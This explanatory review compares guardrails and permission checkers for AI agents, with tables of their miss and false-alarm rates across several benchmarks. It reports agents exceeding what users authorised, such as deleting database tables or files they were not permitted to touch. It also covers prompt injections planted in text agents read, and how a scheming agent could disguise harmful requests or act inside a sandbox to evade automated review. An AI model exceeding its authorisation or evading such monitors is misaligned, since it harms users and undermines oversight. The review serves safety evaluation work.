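Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from the WASP benchmark. Many of the tasks contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. HarmonyGuard, the main competing guardrail, evaluates actions using only the current state.

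| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent also finished more tasks with SafePred, probably because the guardrail suggests what to do next as well as blocking.

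There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, which it was built to do. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with either SafePred or the general safety prompt, although with the prompt it finished only one task. They report that the agent finished 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but they give the same figure for all 100 tasks. Their results for the other 56 imply that it finished 11 of the 44, or 25%, one more than without a guardrail.

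In a separate test on single steps from WASP, SafePred was 90.6% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. Chen and colleagues don't give a miss rate, but it follows from these two figures if one knows the share of steps that were unsafe, u:

miss rate = 0.045 + 0.049 / u.

SafePred missed about 14% of the unsafe steps if half of all steps were unsafe, and about 29% if a fifth were. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had fewer false alarms (2.5%) but slightly lower accuracy (89.4%), so it must have missed more unsafe steps than SafePred.

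SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per task and tripled the time each task took. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller predictor, and the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks when using it. But they trained it on larger models' answers about OS-Harm, so the agent may not do as well on new tasks.

### From single actions to whole tasks

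A guardrail can judge single actions fairly well and still do little for the task as a whole. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether guardrails can classify a proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, given the instruction and the current screen. The paper calls its guardrail reactive because it doesn't forecast later states, but the guardrail still has to judge an action's side effects.

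The test set had 324 actions, 128 of them unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labeling 79.9% of the actions correctly. Its published scores imply that it labeled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe and blocked about 4% of the allowed ones. Since the guardrail also blocks actions it labels unrelated, at most about a fifth of the unsafe actions would have run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 48% of the unsafe actions. DeAction, a guardrail that used the same Claude model, recognized only 21%. Its accuracy was 84% on its developers' benchmark but 58% here.

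Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks in which they had planted a hazard. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains entries from other sites, which the agent should leave alone. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as the guardrail, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guardrail corrected one unsafe run, stopped another, and stopped one run that had been safe without it.

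Planted hazards are probably harder for guardrails to recognize than the other unsafe actions in the test set. No guardrail scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, on actions from tasks with planted hazards. Gemini scored 0.80 on the full set.

Guardrails for household robots have had the opposite problem, too many false alarms. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a room and a proposed action. For instance, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip away is not. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases, yet it was still the most accurate model on 329 real photographs, at 58.4%. Two small models that Choi and colleagues trained for the task scored 51.6% and 54.3%. On a sample of the photographs, people scored 85.6% and both small models scored 50.5%, which is close to chance.

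Choi and colleagues also measured how much a guardrail's explanation affects the precautions that other models choose after reading it. The models chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when the guardrail correctly named both the type of risk and the specific hazard, compared with 28.4% when it got both wrong.

### Optional and enforced predictions

Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether prediction itself makes agents safer. They compared three settings. In the first, the agent acts without a predictor. In the second, it may consult a predictor but can ignore the answer. In the third, a guardrail checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high, and the agent must then revise the action. The same model usually served as both agent and predictor.

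Zhao and colleagues used two simulated environments. In HarnessAudit, agents handle office work such as bookings, complaints and compliance reports, under rules about which tools and records they may use and where information may go. The adherence score, from 0 to 100, falls with each violation. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work, and a third score measures whether the agent chose suitable tools. In IS-Bench, agents do household tasks. The main measure is confirmed safe success, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the safety checks confirm that it did so safely. They also report how often the agent finished the task, safely or not, and how many of its attempted actions failed.

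The office results were as follows:

| Model | Adherence: no prediction | Adherence: optional | Adherence: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
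| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforced checking raised adherence for all four models but lowered completion for three. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, gained 5.78 points of adherence and lost 4.66 points of completion. Most of the adherence gains are probably real, since Qwen's adherence without prediction varied by only two points across three reported baselines. Enforced checking also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

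In the household tasks, enforced checking clearly helped only one model:

| Model | Safe success: no prediction | Safe success: optional | Safe success: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

In the household setting where using the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never called it, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than when no predictor was available. Differences of that size may therefore be due to chance or to the mere mention of the tool. Gemini's 12.6-point gain is harder to explain that way.

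The tradeoff remained when a different model was the predictor. Adherence in Qwen's office work rose by 2.7 points when Gemini checked it and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, compared with 8.3 points when Qwen checked itself. Completion still fell slightly with both Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Optional predictions did little for safety because agents made poor use of them. In the office tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was 0% to 20%. In several runs, the agent treated a risk score of zero as permission to go ahead. One agent asked the predictor about a compliance report it had already drafted, received a score of zero and filed the report. The evaluation found that the agent had broken a rule about access to related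 cases.

### Recall beyond the next step

To test the predictions separately, Zhao and colleagues stopped recorded runs at some action and asked seven models whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The furthest action they asked about was the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks, counting the current action as the first.

For several models, recall of risky actions fell sharply beyond the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen when most actions are harmless, because a predictor that warns less often misses more risky actions but also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that catches 40 of them with 30 false alarms is 96% accurate, and so is one that catches only 15 with 5 false alarms.

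The appendix shows that the pattern varies by model. For Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, recall was lower at every later action than at the first. This held whichever rules the model received, and whether it judged the later action directly or predicted each intermediate step. For the sixth action, with the full rules, predicting each step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it judged directly. In some household tests, recall recovered at later actions.

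These results may make the predictors look worse than they would be as guardrails. The correct answer depends on what the agent did several actions later, so a predictor that predicts a different, harmless continuation is marked wrong. A guardrail that checks every action can also catch the risky one just before it runs. It still needs to predict several actions ahead when an early action does damage that later checks can't prevent.

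### Scrambled and reversed predictions

Zhao and colleagues next altered the predictions to find out whether agents used their content. In some tests they kept the predictor's verdict on each action but deleted the explanation or replaced it with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the verdict as well, so that dangerous actions tended to pass and harmless ones tended to be blocked. The results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks were:

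| Feedback | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |

When the guardrail's predictions were reversed, the agent scored highest on adherence but finished hardly any of its work, since an agent that does very little breaks few rules. The result was even more extreme with Gemini, which had perfect adherence and a completion score of 4.7. Comparing guardrails on adherence alone would therefore favor the one whose predictions are always wrong.

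Zhao and colleagues conclude from the test with unrelated explanations that safety gains need not come from faithful use of a prediction. The verdicts in that test were still the predictor's own, so the result is less damaging to guardrails than it may sound. Qwen apparently relied on the block to stay within the rules and on the explanation to find another way to finish the task. This fits the finding by Choi and colleagues that accurate explanations lead to better precautions. Gemini seems to have relied on the explanation for both, since unrelated text lowered both its rule adherence and its task completion.

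In one household run, a guardrail correctly blocked a dangerous action but later allowed it. The agent had to pour water into a mug near a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

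### Testing an action in a copy

To test whether better predictions would help, Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with an observation. They first ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the outcome against the safety rules. The feedback was therefore correct about what the action would do, as far as the available checks could tell.

Two of the three models gained almost nothing. Qwen's adherence was 84.7 with sandbox results and 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and GLM's scores were 73.8 and 74.5. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it also finished slightly more work.

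For Qwen and GLM, wrong forecasts of immediate effects don't seem to have caused most of the remaining violations. An action can pass every sandbox check and still set up a later violation, as when an agent collects private records before publishing them. The agent may also ignore what an earlier result implied. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much each of these contributed.

Sandbox results are more useful when a single command has dangerous effects that its text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox and reports the effects to the model that decides whether to approve it. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote part of the source code. With the sandbox report, the approving model blocked the command, and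 the agent copied the files itself. In another test, a database update also deleted three tables. Approval typically took about three seconds with or without the report, because the report condenses the raw record by more than 99%.

A test like this would reveal the links in the company's test folder if the copy included both the links and the files they point to. It can't show what people or outside systems will do after the real command runs.

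### Error rates of deployed checkers

The most widely used guardrails are the automatic approval systems in coding agents. They are closer to classifiers than to SafePred, since they mainly check whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate a command's real effects as well as its wording.

Claude Code's auto mode runs some actions, such as reading files and editing the project, without a check. A classifier reviews the rest in two stages. A quick first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't argue for approval and text it has read can't influence the classifier directly.

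OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox with limited permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewing agent refused seven.

Both companies have published miss rates:

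| System | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped the request | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that overstepped the request | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

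Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal work, so its false alarm rate there was probably about 0.9% or less.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. For the company with 10 million actions, 100 of them dangerous, adding the second stage would avoid about 810,000 false alarms but let through about ten more dangerous actions.

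In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Predicting the action's effects more accurately would not correct this kind of mistake.

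The 1,053 planted commands come from the study in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and people chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

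### When nobody stated the rule

An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague limits. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, but under the answer key, it may delete only the user's own files. The agents' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the limits, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted ones. None of the checkers was reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

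Most of these errors say little about the checkers' ability to judge actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses: original request | Misses: rule stated | False alarms: original request | False alarms: rule stated |
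|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers' verdicts on the same action can vary. For example, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions.

Stating the rule reduced both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce both. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions with a stronger checker. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

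Checkers still made some errors when they were told the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier command. In a common test setup, checkers that knew the rule missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the earlier output and 4% with it. Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from its classifier therefore protects against prompt injections but makes some mistakes more likely. In one run, Codex rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and still approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible.

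The clearest improvement was in the agents. When Yang and colleagues ran the tasks again with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so there were none for the checkers to detect.

### Rare harms, supplied rules and evasive agents

Researchers make harm common in these tests because they would otherwise learn little from a few hundred cases. The agent in OSGuard finished 38% of its tasks unsafely without a guardrail, and the GPT-4o agent broke the rules in 45% of the WASP tasks. Most of the harms are also modest, such as deleting the wrong browser history. A guardrail that handles them well may still miss a kind of disaster that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. Even that many commands are too few to establish a miss rate below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 cases.

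The researchers usually supply the rules too. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced its benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues wrote their rules from the answer key. A company would have to write its own. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the full rules for household tasks with rules extracted from other examples or with general safety advice, recall was often weak, even where accuracy was high. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred sometimes treated an attacker's text on the screen as a generic warning, and they conclude that unclear policies limit how well a predictive guardrail can work.

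Few of the agents in these tests try to get past the guardrail. Chen and colleagues assume an agent with no malicious intent, and Yang and colleagues do not study attackers who adapt to the checker's verdicts. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened version caught about half of those that auto mode had previously missed. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to similar attacks, but the attacks did not come from an agent learning from its own blocked attempts.

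Another evaluation for Anthropic found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without auto mode, so the first result mostly measures the models' own resistance.

Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. They caution against treating it as "a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look harmless. It could also do damage inside the sandbox, because Auto-review evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.
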